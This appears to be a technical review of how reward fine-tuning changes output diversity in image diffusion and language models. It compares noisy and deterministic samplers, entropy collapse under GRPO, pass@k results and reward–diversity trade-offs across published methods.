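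When $T = 3$ and eta = 1, $S = 10$. The starting noise has variance 9 instead of the exact value, 10. The deterministic sampler shrinks this shortfall of 1 by a factor of 10, so its output variance is 0.90. The noisy sampler shrinks it by a factor of 100, because it replaces more of the starting noise with fresh noise, so its output variance is 0.99.

The means differ because tuning moves the destination, $-\theta$, but leaves the starting noise centred on 0. On average, a noisy path covers 90% of the distance from 0 to $-\theta$, while a deterministic path covers 68%. When beta is close to 0, tuning sets the destination at 1.11 so that the noisy sampler's mean is exactly 1, which leaves the deterministic sampler's mean at 0.76. If the starting noise were also centred on $-\theta$, both samplers would have mean $-\theta$.

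Expected reward is minus the sum of the variance and the squared mean offset, so the *reward gap*, the noisy sampler's expected reward minus the deterministic sampler's, is

$$\left(S^{-(1+\eta^2)} - S^{-1}\right) + \left((1-\mu_{det})^2 - (1-\mu_{noisy})^2\right).$$

The first bracket is negative, because the deterministic sampler has less variance. The second is positive, because its mean falls further short of the target. Either can be larger:

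| Beta | Noisy mean | Deterministic mean | Noisy reward | Deterministic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 1.000 | 0.760 | −0.990 | −0.958 |
| 0.222 | 0.900 | 0.684 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.380 | −1.240 | −1.285 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.127 | −1.684 | −1.663 |

With almost no penalty, the deterministic sampler's offset of 0.24 lowers its reward by only 0.058, less than the 0.09 it gains from lower variance. At beta = 2, both means are well short of the target, where the squared offset grows faster, so the deterministic sampler's extra shortfall of 0.12 lowers its reward by 0.135. At beta = 10, tuning has moved neither mean far, and the deterministic sampler's lower variance again gives it the higher reward. The noisy sampler scores higher only when beta is between about 0.22 and 6.5.

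### A control that moves only the mean

Neither variance depends on $\theta$ or on beta, so tuning in this model can't narrow the sampler, however weak the penalty. As beta approaches 0, the tilted distribution's expected reward approaches 0, but the noisy sampler's approaches −0.990, entirely because of its variance. At beta = 2, both have mean 0.5, but the tilted distribution's variance is 0.5, so its expected reward is −0.75, compared with −1.24 for the noisy sampler. The theorems therefore show how removing the sampling noise affects a sampler whose spread is unchanged by tuning, not whether tuning would reduce that spread.

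An extension to data with several modes has the same limit. Sheng and colleagues assume a mixture of normal distributions whose centres all lie at right angles to the direction of the target. The reward is minus the squared distance to the target, so it penalises the distance between the modes. All the modes remain anyway, because a shift moves them together and can't merge or remove any of them.

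### The printed bounds

The theorem for the variance-exploding model bounds the gap by $1/(2T)$, up to terms that shrink faster than $1/T$. The closed forms agree with this bound, giving a gap of $2a(1-a)/T$ to leading order, where $a = 2/(2+\beta)$. This is largest at $\beta = 2$, where it equals $1/(2T)$. At $T = 100$, $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the exact gap is 0.0049 and the bound is 0.0050.

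Two other printed results do not hold as stated. One concerns a "variance-preserving" model, in which the noising process shrinks the data as it adds noise, keeping the variance at 1. Both samplers then have variance 1, so the gap comes only from the difference in their means. The theorem gives a bound of $e^{-T^2}/2$, but the proof in the revised version gives the much larger $e^{-T^2/2}/2$. At $T = 3$, eta = 1 and beta = 2, the exact gap is 0.0055. The proof's bound is 0.0056, while the printed bound is 0.00006, about 90 times too small. The gap still vanishes quickly as $T$ grows, so the qualitative conclusion holds.

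Both theorems give a lower bound on the improvement from tuning, defined as the deterministic sampler's expected reward after tuning minus the reference sampler's. This bound tends to 1 as $T$ grows, whatever the value of beta. But the untuned reward tends to −2 and the tuned reward to $-1-(1-a)^2$, so the improvement tends to $1-(1-a)^2$, which is 0.75 at beta = 2 and approaches 1 only as beta goes to 0. The proof drops the term $(1-a)^2$ before its last line.

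For general diffusion models, Sheng and colleagues bound the distance between the two output distributions by a constant times the larger of $\eta$ and $\eta^2$. They use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the reward can't change faster than some fixed rate, the gap in expected reward obeys a similar bound. The result requires only that the network's score be smooth and of limited average size. But the constant in the proof grows exponentially with the steepness of the score, so the bound may be far too loose to be informative for a large image model. It also doesn't show which sampler has the higher expected reward.

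### Tuning that works at any noise level

Training can remove the mismatch in principle. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) calls a noise schedule *memoryless* if the finished output is statistically independent of the starting noise. Tuning changes the path but not the starting noise, so if that noise partly determines the output, ordinary KL-penalised tuning of the path can't produce the tilted distribution exactly. Under the paper's theorem, which covers a particular family of samplers, developers must tune with one specific memoryless schedule if they want to sample from the tilted distribution with whichever schedule they choose afterwards. According to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), a model tuned with any other schedule must use that same schedule at generation.

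In the Gaussian example with $T = 3$ and eta = 1, the starting noise accounts for 0.09 of the noisy sampler's variance of 0.99, so the output still depends partly on where it started. With eta = 0, the starting noise accounts for all the variance. As $T$ grows, the noisy sampler's dependence on the starting noise fades and the gap between the samplers closes. Even then, neither sampler reaches the tilted distribution, because the theorem in *Adjoint Matching* assumes that tuning can change the path freely, but here it can adjust only $\theta$.

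A computer also has to approximate the continuous process with a limited number of steps. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) warns that the memoryless schedule adds very large noise early in generation, which may weaken the learning signal. Its implementation has to cap the noise near the start and take smaller steps.

### Stable Diffusion with DDPO

Sheng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), a policy-gradient method whose objective, as they define it, is expected reward alone, with no KL penalty. They used 50 denoising steps and, for the main runs, prompts drawn from 398 animal names. The rewards were PickScore and ImageReward, which is also learned from human preferences. After 200 training steps, each model had these scores on the reward it was trained on:

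| Eta in training | ImageReward, noisy | ImageReward, deterministic | PickScore, noisy | PickScore, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.918 | 0.837 | 21.28 | 21.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.031 | 0.915 | 21.33 | 21.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.907 | 0.771 | 21.36 | 21.10 |

Images sampled with noise scored higher every time. Images sampled without it still scored much higher than before tuning, when they scored 0.320 on ImageReward and 20.69 on PickScore, so most of the improvement remained without the noise.

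Sheng and colleagues conclude that eta = 1.2 generally works best, but the evidence is thin. Another of their tables includes the same ImageReward run at eta = 1.2 but lists the untuned model's score as 0.382 instead of 0.320. The 0.062 difference is nearly as large as the 0.078 by which eta = 1.2 beat eta = 1.0 with deterministic sampling, and the tables have no error bars.

They then continued the PickScore training at eta = 1.2 until it failed. The last two columns give the noisy sampler's lead on two scores that this run did not train on, ImageReward and a predictor of aesthetic ratings:

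| Training step | PickScore, noisy | PickScore, deterministic | Difference | ImageReward gap | Aesthetic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.823 | 20.730 | 0.093 | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| 400 | 21.647 | 21.500 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.078 |
| 800 | 22.068 | 21.883 | 0.185 | 0.057 | 0.072 |
| 1,200 | 22.306 | 22.195 | 0.111 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| 1,400 | 22.417 | 22.318 | 0.099 | 0.020 | −0.010 |
| 1,476 | 18.920 | 17.044 | 1.876 | 0.564 | 0.685 |

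At step 1,476 the reward collapsed, which is a different failure from mode collapse. Both samplers scored well below the untuned model, and the deterministic one fell further. The paper lists the final PickScore gap as 0.907, but that is about half the difference between the two scores it reports.

According to the abstract of the conference version, "reward gaps consistently narrow over training". Before the collapse, this was broadly true of the ImageReward and aesthetic scores. On PickScore, the reward the model was trained on, the gap doubled by step 800 and then returned to about its starting size.

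A gap at step 0 can't come from tuning. In the exact theory, the two samplers have almost the same distribution at that point, so the gap must come from the approximations: an imperfect network, a limited number of steps, and probably guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt and so changes the score. Tuning can also cause a gap by changing the path, as the Gaussian example shows, but these experiments don't separate that effect from the effect of the approximations.

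### FLUX with MixGRPO

The second generator was FLUX.1, a *flow-matching* model, which predicts a velocity that carries starting noise to a finished image. Its ordinary sampler is therefore deterministic. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) describes the usual way to make such a sampler random for GRPO, which is to add noise at each step and a compensating term that preserves the distribution. MixGRPO does this only within a sliding window of steps and leaves the other steps deterministic.

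Sheng and colleagues trained FLUX on an equally weighted combination of rewards, with 15 denoising steps and groups of 12 images. The gap between the deterministic and mixed samplers narrowed during training, but at eta = 1.2 the deterministic sampler consistently scored higher on ImageReward, the opposite of the DDPO result. In the first version of their paper, they mistakenly said that deterministic sampling scores higher under DDPO and lower under MixGRPO. In the revised version, they say only that the sign of the gap depends on the dynamics and the algorithm.

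The two experiments differ in the model, the training method, the rewards and the number of steps, so they can't show why the sign changed. The number of steps is one plausible reason. *PRECISE* (2026) uses a toy example to show that existing noisy samplers for flow models can deviate from the intended process at the small step counts used in reward tuning, in some cases by adding too much noise. That would lower the quality of images generated with sampling noise but not those generated without it.

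### Spread of rewards and spread of images

Sheng and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the rewards. Over 200 steps of ImageReward training at eta = 1.2 on the animal prompts, it fell from 0.799 to 0.652 with noisy sampling and from 0.814 to 0.709 with deterministic sampling. On 300 prompts that were more detailed, it fell from 0.997 to 0.727 with noisy sampling and from 1.030 to 0.795 with deterministic sampling.

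Rewards can become more alike while the images stay just as varied, as the Gaussian example shows. For a normal sampler with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the variance of the reward $-(x-1)^2$ is $2v^2 + 4v(\mu-1)^2$. With $v = 0.99$, moving the mean from 0 to 1 cuts the standard deviation of the reward by 42%, from 2.43 to 1.40, without changing the variance of the outputs. Every score in these experiments measures the quality of single images, so the scores can't show whether the tuned models produced fewer kinds of picture.

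## What reward tuning has done to diversity in language and image models

Researchers test whether tuning makes a model's outputs more alike by drawing many outputs and comparing them. In an early comparison, Kirk and colleagues found that language models produce less diverse outputs after reinforcement learning from human feedback than after supervised training alone, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* notes. Much of the later work on language models uses mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer. The image studies use learned rewards, which a model can exploit.

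### Entropy in reasoning models

Cui, Zhang and colleagues tracked entropy and test scores together in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Their measure, policy entropy, is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in the generated text. They tuned eleven open models from four families with GRPO and two other methods, using no KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in score. The two quantities fit the formula

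$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is the score, $H$ is the entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. As entropy approaches zero, the score approaches $b - a$, which the formula treats as the ceiling.

At low entropy this curve is close to a straight line, because $e^H$ is then about $1 + H$. By the time entropy has fallen by 73%, the formula predicts 76% of the gain for a model that starts at 0.3 nats per token and 78% for one that starts at 0.5, while a straight line would give 73%. The fit comes from runs in which entropy fell steadily while scores rose, so it can't show that losing entropy caused the gain. Cui and colleagues also designed two methods that restrain the updates most responsible for the loss of entropy, and these scored higher than GRPO. If the same formula held for every training method, any method that kept more entropy would score lower. According to verl's *Recipe*,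 a documentation page for the training library, the average improvement over GRPO was 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also found that preserving entropy helped another reasoning model. It compared entropy bonuses with weights of 0.001 and 0.005. The larger bonus was better at preventing entropy collapse and led to higher test accuracy.

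Later comparisons find no consistent relation between entropy and performance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the correlation depends heavily on the task, although models that lost more entropy also had less accurate confidence in their answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, when they always chose the most likely token. Among the larger models, DAPO had the highest accuracy on this test, 77.2%. With 64 tries per problem, it reached 92.6%, behind two other methods at 94.0% and 94.8%.

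GRPO's clipping rule can change a model's entropy even when the reward favors no answer. The rule has one limit for increases in a token's probability and another for decreases. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the rule on a small Qwen model with random rewards, so no answer was better than another on average. The limit on increases still lowered entropy, and the limit on decreases raised it. Both limits also affected entropy when a larger model trained on real rewards. Models trained with the same reward but different clipping limits may therefore lose different amounts of entropy.

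Answer length can also distort policy entropy as a measure of variety. The formula in *No Free Lunch* (2025) divides each answer's total entropy by its number of tokens. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and a total entropy of 20 nats, or 0.2 nats per token. If training adds 300 completely predictable tokens, the average drops to 0.05, although the answers vary exactly as much as before. A fall in policy entropy during training is therefore weak evidence of lost variety unless the researchers also report how answer length changed.

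### Base and tuned models with many tries

Pass@k avoids this difficulty because it counts solved problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare base models with versions tuned on right-or-wrong rewards. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Other developers had tuned these from the base models with GRPO, without a supervised stage first.

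The tuned models solved more problems when each model had one try per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 tries. Two other tuned models, chosen for their strong results on a hard competition test, were nearly 30% ahead of their base models at one try but also fell behind as the number of tries increased. During training, the share of problems solved in one try (pass@1) rose, while the share solved within 256 tries (pass@256) fell.

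A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. After tuning, the chance is 90% on three fifths of the problems and 0.01% on the rest. Pass@1 rises to 54%, but pass@128 falls to 60.5%, so the tuned model is far worse for someone who can check 128 answers.

With so many tries, a base model might reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Each model had solved 25 problems on which its average accuracy was below 5%. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the tuned model for 23 of its 25. They found the same crossover in programming, where an answer must pass unit tests and can hardly do so by luck.

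The objective alone does not predict this crossover. Let $q$ be the base model's chance of answering a problem correctly, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At the optimum under a KL penalty, the chance is

$$q' = \frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - q + q\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

which is never smaller than $q$. A model at this optimum would match or beat its base model on every problem, however many tries it had. Since the curves cross, tuning must have made some problems harder for the model. Shared weights could do this, because reinforcing one method on the training problems can suppress another method that a test problem needs. Sampling during training could also do it if the model rarely drew a correct answer to some problems.

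The sampling settings may exaggerate the loss. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 95%. Suppose a tuned model gives two valid next steps probabilities of 90% and 10%. The temperature setting shifts these to 97.5% and 2.5%, and if the program applies top-p next, it removes the second step entirely. A base model with a 70/30 split keeps both steps, at 80% and 20%. The tuned model's weights would still give the rarer step some probability, but that step would never appear in the samples. Yue and colleagues also examined other temperatures. A comparison with top-p switched off would isolate the change in the weights.

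Some researchers conclude that current training makes a model better at finding answers its base model could already produce, and that the base model sets the limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training that presents problems in a planned order. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a new ability. If a base model fails a problem in all of 1,024 tries, its chance of success is probably below 0.3%, but it need not be zero. A tuned model that solves the problem half the time is then at least 170 times more likely to succeed. The practical gain is the same whether this counts as a new ability or a better search for an old one.

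Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one. Distilled models often solved problems that their base models could not, so further training does not always reduce the number of problems a model can solve with many tries.

### Self-distillation compared with GRPO

In *self-distillation*, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers a question. The teacher sees the same question together with a correct answer, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* compares this method with GRPO on multiple-choice science questions. The averages over four subjects and three training runs, in per cent, were:

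| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Gain from extra tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 | 6.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 | 22.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 | 6.4 |

Self-distillation gave better single answers than GRPO but gained less from extra tries. On multiple-choice questions, though, extra tries also raise the score from guessing. With four options, random guessing would score 25% on one try and 99% on 16. Some of GRPO's advantage at 16 tries could therefore come from less consistent guesses on questions the model did not understand.

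A second experiment directly measured the variety of the model's methods. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B star-shaped graphs in which several routes led from the centre to a target, each through a different category of things, such as birds or fruits. They drew 64 answers per graph and counted the categories covered. Self-distillation covered the fewest and GRPO somewhat more. GRPO with an added reward for answers that differed from others in their group covered the most. In a harder test, the researchers cut a link on the routes to one of the two targets. The self-distilled model failed there because it had learned only the easy routes.

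The paper explains the difference by deriving what self-distillation would produce at its optimum. Suppose the base model gives two correct answers at a ratio of $k$ to 1. After self-distillation with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ratio is

$$k\,\exp\left(\frac{D}{1+\beta}\right).$$

Here $D$ is the average change in the first answer's log-probability when the teacher sees a demonstration, minus the same average for the second answer. If the base ratio is 3 to 1 and each demonstration triples the odds of its own kind of answer, three quarters of the demonstrations are of the common kind, so $D$ is (0.75 − 0.25) ln 3 = 0.549. The ratio then rises to 5.2 to 1 with no KL penalty and to 3.9 to 1 with $\beta = 1$. The optimum for a right-or-wrong reward with a KL penalty would keep it at 3 to 1.

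The derivation assumes a fixed teacher, but in most practical versions the teacher gradually follows the student. If the model with the 5.2 to 1 ratio became the teacher and supplied the demonstrations for a second round, the ratio would rise to about 11 to 1. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation collapsed onto one region at every penalty strength tested, while GRPO with any positive KL penalty kept both. In the graph task, even varied demonstrations from other models did not prevent the loss of diversity.

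These experiments also show that token entropy can be a misleading measure of diversity. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but gained less from extra tries. Their outputs may have varied in wording but not in final answer.

### Reward and diversity in image models

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) claim that maximising expected reward leads to collapse, whatever the tuning method. Their proof allows any distribution over images, so the optimum puts all the probability on the image or images with the highest reward.

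The proof offers an explanation for why an earlier attempt to prevent collapse failed. Other researchers had randomly switched off most of the reward model at each step. Averaged over the random choices, this is another fixed reward with its own best image, so the model can still collapse onto that image.

Jena and colleagues claim too much when they include direct preference optimisation (DPO) among the methods their proof covers. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, and its derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty, whose optimum is the tilted distribution. They also call the concentration "reward hacking", which usually means exploiting flaws in a reward, but their proof doesn't depend on a flaw, since a perfect reward with one best image has the same kind of optimum.

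One study tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2, both rewards learned from human preferences, using DRaFT, a method that passes the gradient of the reward back into the image generator. The researchers generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts, with the same random seeds for the base and tuned models, and plotted reward against several measures of diversity. DRaFT without any restraint had the highest reward, but its images for a prompt had similar poses and backgrounds. Restraining it preserved more diversity but lowered the reward somewhat.

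The effect of the KL penalty differed between models. SDXL produced good images at a penalty strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. In theory, a very strong penalty should return the base model, so the breakdown probably came from the training procedure. Jena and colleagues approximated the penalty by comparing the noise predictions of the tuned and base models, and they used gradients from only the last denoising steps.

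One of their measures, Fréchet inception distance (FID), mixes up spread and movement. For normal distributions in one dimension, it is

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the means and standard deviations. If the base model has a standard deviation of 1, a tuned model that moves its mean by 1 and keeps all its spread has an FID of 1. So does a tuned model that keeps its mean and loses all its spread. Jena and colleagues therefore introduced a *spectral distance*, which compares only the variances along the main directions of variation. It gives 0 for the first tuned model and 1 for the second. But it would also give 1 to a model with twice the original variance, so a large spectral distance does not always mean a loss of spread.

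They also proposed a remedy, annealed importance guidance, which mostly follows the base model early in generation and the tuned model later. With PickScore as the reward, it kept more diversity at a given reward than either a KL penalty or scaling down the change in the weights. In a study, 36 participants judged its images more diverse than DRaFT's in about 77 to 87% of votes, depending on the model and reward. Both methods used the same tuned weights in the later steps, so the tuned model's early steps, which settle the overall composition, must have caused much of the loss of diversity.

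### Comparing ways of tuning image models

Results with SQDF, the method Kang and colleagues propose, support this explanation. SQDF multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each step further from the finished image, while the KL penalty keeps its full weight. Over 50 steps, the reward's weight ranges from about 0.006 at the first step to 1 at the last. When Kang and colleagues removed the discount, the reward eventually rose higher, but diversity and agreement with the prompt dropped significantly.

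They compared SQDF with other methods using an aesthetic predictor as the reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for their method, DAV, in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*. Their comparison included DAS, which searches for high-reward images during generation without changing the model's weights. Both teams measured diversity by LPIPS distance and used ImageReward to check whether the images still matched their prompts.

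| Base model and study | Method | Aesthetic reward | LPIPS distance | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Lee and colleagues | None | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| | DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| | DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| | DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| | DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| SDXL, Kang and colleagues | None | 5.45 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| | DRaFT | 7.18 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| | SQDF | 7.86 | 0.51 | 1.21 |

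Every tuned model was less diverse than its base model, but the amount of diversity lost depended on the method. DAV and SQDF both reached a higher reward than DRaFT and lost less diversity. On SDXL, the average DreamSim distance fell from 0.72 to 0.57 with SQDF and to 0.48 with DRaFT.

These LPIPS and DreamSim figures mostly measure distances between images for different prompts. Kang and colleagues generated 32 images for each of 45 animal prompts and averaged the distances between all pairs. Only about 2% of those pairs share a prompt. If all 32 images for each prompt were identical, and images for different prompts stayed as far apart as before, the average distance would fall by only about 2%. DRaFT's LPIPS distance on SDXL fell by 17%, so images of different animals must have become more alike. Kang and colleagues describe backgrounds and textures converging in this way.

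The aesthetic reward encourages this because it scores the picture without reference to the prompt. A model that maximised this reward alone would therefore produce the same highest-scoring image whatever the user asked for. A reward that depends on the prompt, such as PickScore, has a different best image for each prompt. Distances between images generated from the same prompt are a better test of whether a user who asks twice for a bee will see two different pictures. Lee and colleagues also measured these distances and found that DAV preserved them better than the earlier methods did.

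Kang and colleagues also ran a test limited to 15,360 reward queries. SQDF reached an aesthetic reward of 7.87 with a DreamSim distance of 0.53 or 0.54, depending on the version. SEIKO, an earlier method with a KL penalty, reached 7.80 with a distance of 0.24 in one version and 7.49 with 0.32 in the other. They attribute the difference to their method because both methods use the same KL framework. But they set the penalty strength to 1 for SQDF and 0.01 for SEIKO. The methods apply the penalty differently, so the two strengths are not directly comparable, but a weaker penalty could explain part of SEIKO's lower diversity.

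### Separating the causes

A weak KL penalty is a plausible cause of lost diversity wherever developers set the penalty close to zero. To test this, researchers must vary the penalty while keeping the model and reward function fixed, then compare diversity at equal reward. Kang and colleagues did so for SQDF, DDPO and DRaFT, with three penalty strengths each. At similar rewards, SQDF mostly kept more diversity than the other two, so penalty strength is not the only factor. Cui and colleagues used no penalty in any of their runs, so their results show how quickly entropy can fall without one, but not how much entropy a penalty would have preserved.

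Supervised training before the reward stage could also have narrowed a model's outputs. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had no such training, so it can't explain their loss of coverage. Kirk and colleagues' comparison also points to the reward stage, since it starts from models that have already had supervised training.

A reward that rises while independent scores fall is a sign of exploitation. This happened with DRaFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where ImageReward dropped from 0.90 to 0.19, so some of the lost diversity may reflect images that all went wrong in the same way. With DAV, ImageReward rose slightly, to 0.95, but LPIPS distance still fell from 0.65 to 0.53, so tuning can reduce diversity without obvious exploitation. The programming results of Yue and colleagues support this, because unit tests are much harder to exploit than a learned reward.

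Human preferences add another possible cause. If raters favour text that sounds typical, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to favour it too. Suppose the learned reward is $r(x) = u(x) + \alpha \ln p_{ref}(x)$, where $u$ is the true quality and $\alpha$ measures the preference for typical text. The tilted distribution is then

$$p_\beta(x) \propto p_{ref}(x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{u(x)/\beta}.$$

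If two answers are equally good but the reference model makes one 4 times as likely as the other, tuning changes that ratio to $4^{1+\alpha/\beta}$ to 1. For $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 8 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 4,100 to 1 at $\beta = 0.01$. When the KL penalty is weak, a slight bias in the ratings can practically eliminate a good but unusual answer.

This bias can't explain the loss of diversity in mathematics and programming, where no human rates the answers, but it could matter a great deal for stories, advice and conversation. Researchers could measure it by asking people to choose between answers of equal quality and checking whether they tend to prefer the one that has the higher probability under the base model. They could then subtract the bias from the reward, repeat the tuning and see how much diversity returned.

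The evidence from open-ended writing is weaker on causes. Studies of finished models have repeatedly found the same lighthouse keeper, stock words and rhymes, but these studies can't show which stage of training caused the repetition. The experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues on user conversations does isolate the reward stage, and it found that variety of meaning fell while variety of wording rose.

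Two samplers can have the same expected reward but differ in diversity. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRaFT and DAS both reached a reward of 7.22, but DRaFT had an LPIPS distance of 0.46, while DAS kept the base model's 0.65. DRaFT therefore did not have to give up diversity to reach that reward. Using expected reward as the objective allows this loss because both samplers score equally, and the tuning method determines how much diversity is lost at a given reward. The choice of method matters less as the reward approaches its maximum, because fewer images score that highly.

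### Diversity among good outputs

A base model may seem diverse partly because many of its outputs are bad in different ways. Suppose a base model writes 100 stories, each with a different plot, and only ten are good enough to read. A tuned model writes 100 stories with 25 different plots, and 90 of them are good stories that cover 20 plots. The base model has four times as many plots overall, but the tuned model has twice as many among the good stories.

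With a quality bar, the result also depends on how many outputs people draw. If the base model kept inventing new plots at the same rate, 1,000 stories would include 100 good ones with different plots, while the tuned model might still have only its 20. Yue and colleagues found the same kind of crossover using pass@k, which also has a quality bar because wrong answers don't count. Tuning has increased the useful variety for someone who wants a few good stories, but someone who can generate thousands and filter them may prefer the base model.

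Some diversity loss remains even when only good outputs are counted. Wang and colleagues counted only correct paths in their graph experiment, and the variety still disappeared. In the self-distillation study's graph task, the researchers counted the categories in all 64 answers, including wrong ones. Counting only correct routes would show more clearly how many working methods each model had kept.

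Longer answers can also make a tuned model look less diverse than it is. Suppose there are five reasonable treatments for a minor illness. A base model names one at random each time, while a tuned model lists all five every time. The entropy over answers falls from ln 5, or 1.61 nats, to zero, but a user who asks once sees all five treatments instead of one. To detect this, researchers can split answers into separate claims and count how many different ones appear in one answer, two answers and so on. The base model would need about 11 answers on average to mention all five treatments.

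This defence works for advice and factual questions, where one answer can include several alternatives. It works less well for a picture of a bee, or for a story, which would become a different kind of story if it followed five plots at once. It also fails when the tuned model's longer answers only explain one approach in more detail.

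## When spread is worth the reward it costs

A user who wants one story needs a different sampler from a user who wants to choose from twenty. If the user sees only one answer, uncertainty about the reward, such as not knowing exactly what they want, does not by itself favour spread.

### One answer and an uncertain target

Take the quadratic reward $-(x-c)^2$ and suppose that the target $c$ is uncertain, with mean $m$. The sampler has no information about $c$, so $x$ and $c$ are independent, and their difference has mean $\mu - m$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(c)$. The expected reward is therefore

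$$E[r] = -\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(c) + (\mu-m)^2\right).$$

The target's variance adds a loss that no sampler can avoid. The sampler's own variance adds a further loss, as large as it would be if the target were known, so the best sampler always outputs $m$.

Suppose the target is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the reward is the negative squared error. A sampler that always answers 0 is never right, but it is always off by 1, so its expected reward is −1. A sampler that answers −1 or +1 at random is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its expected reward is −2.

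When the reward function is uncertain, averaging over the possible functions gives each output a single average reward. As with a known reward, no mixture of outputs can have a higher average reward than the best single output.

This changes if the prompt contains a hint about the target, because the expected reward then gains a term $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,c)$. If the hint always reveals the target, a sampler that follows it has variance 1 and covariance 1, so its expected reward is $-(1+1-2) = 0$. Its outputs vary across prompts, but it always gives the same output for a given prompt.

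### Keeping the best of several draws

Suppose the sampler draws $k$ independent answers and someone who knows the target keeps the closest. Answering 0 every time still scores −1. A sampler that picks −1 or +1 at random loses 4 only when all $k$ draws miss, which has probability $2^{-k}$, so its expected score is $-4/2^k$. The last column is for a sampler that answers 0 half the time and −1 and +1 a quarter of the time each.

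| Draws | Always 0 | −1 or +1 at random | −1, 0 or +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.47 |
| 10 | −1 | −0.004 | −0.056 |

With one draw, spread only lowers the reward. With two or three draws, a mixture that includes the safe answer does best of the three options, and with ten draws the sampler can leave that answer out.

Spread is useful because a person or program can select among the draws, so the benefit depends on how well they select. If they choose at random, the second sampler's expected reward is still −2, however many draws there are. With three draws, it beats the constant answer only if the selector picks correctly between −1 and +1 more than five times in six. Unit tests can often select this accurately for code. A user looking at four pictures knows which one she likes, but someone who asks for a diagnosis usually can't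 tell which of three is right.

Independent draws are also an inefficient way to cover the possibilities. Two random draws from −1 and +1 are the same half the time, whereas a program that always outputs one of each scores 0.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, study a related case where the sampler keeps trying until it succeeds. If it produces the right answer with probability $\pi$ on each try, it needs $1/\pi$ tries on average. They prove that the expected number of tries is lowest when the sampler gives each answer a probability proportional to the square root of that answer's chance of being right.

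For example, suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar with probability 0.1. The square roots of these probabilities are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the best sampler looks left 75% of the time and needs 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 tries on average. Looking left 90% of the time takes 2 tries on average, as does choosing each jar half the time. A sampler that always looks left never finds the cookie if it is in the right jar.

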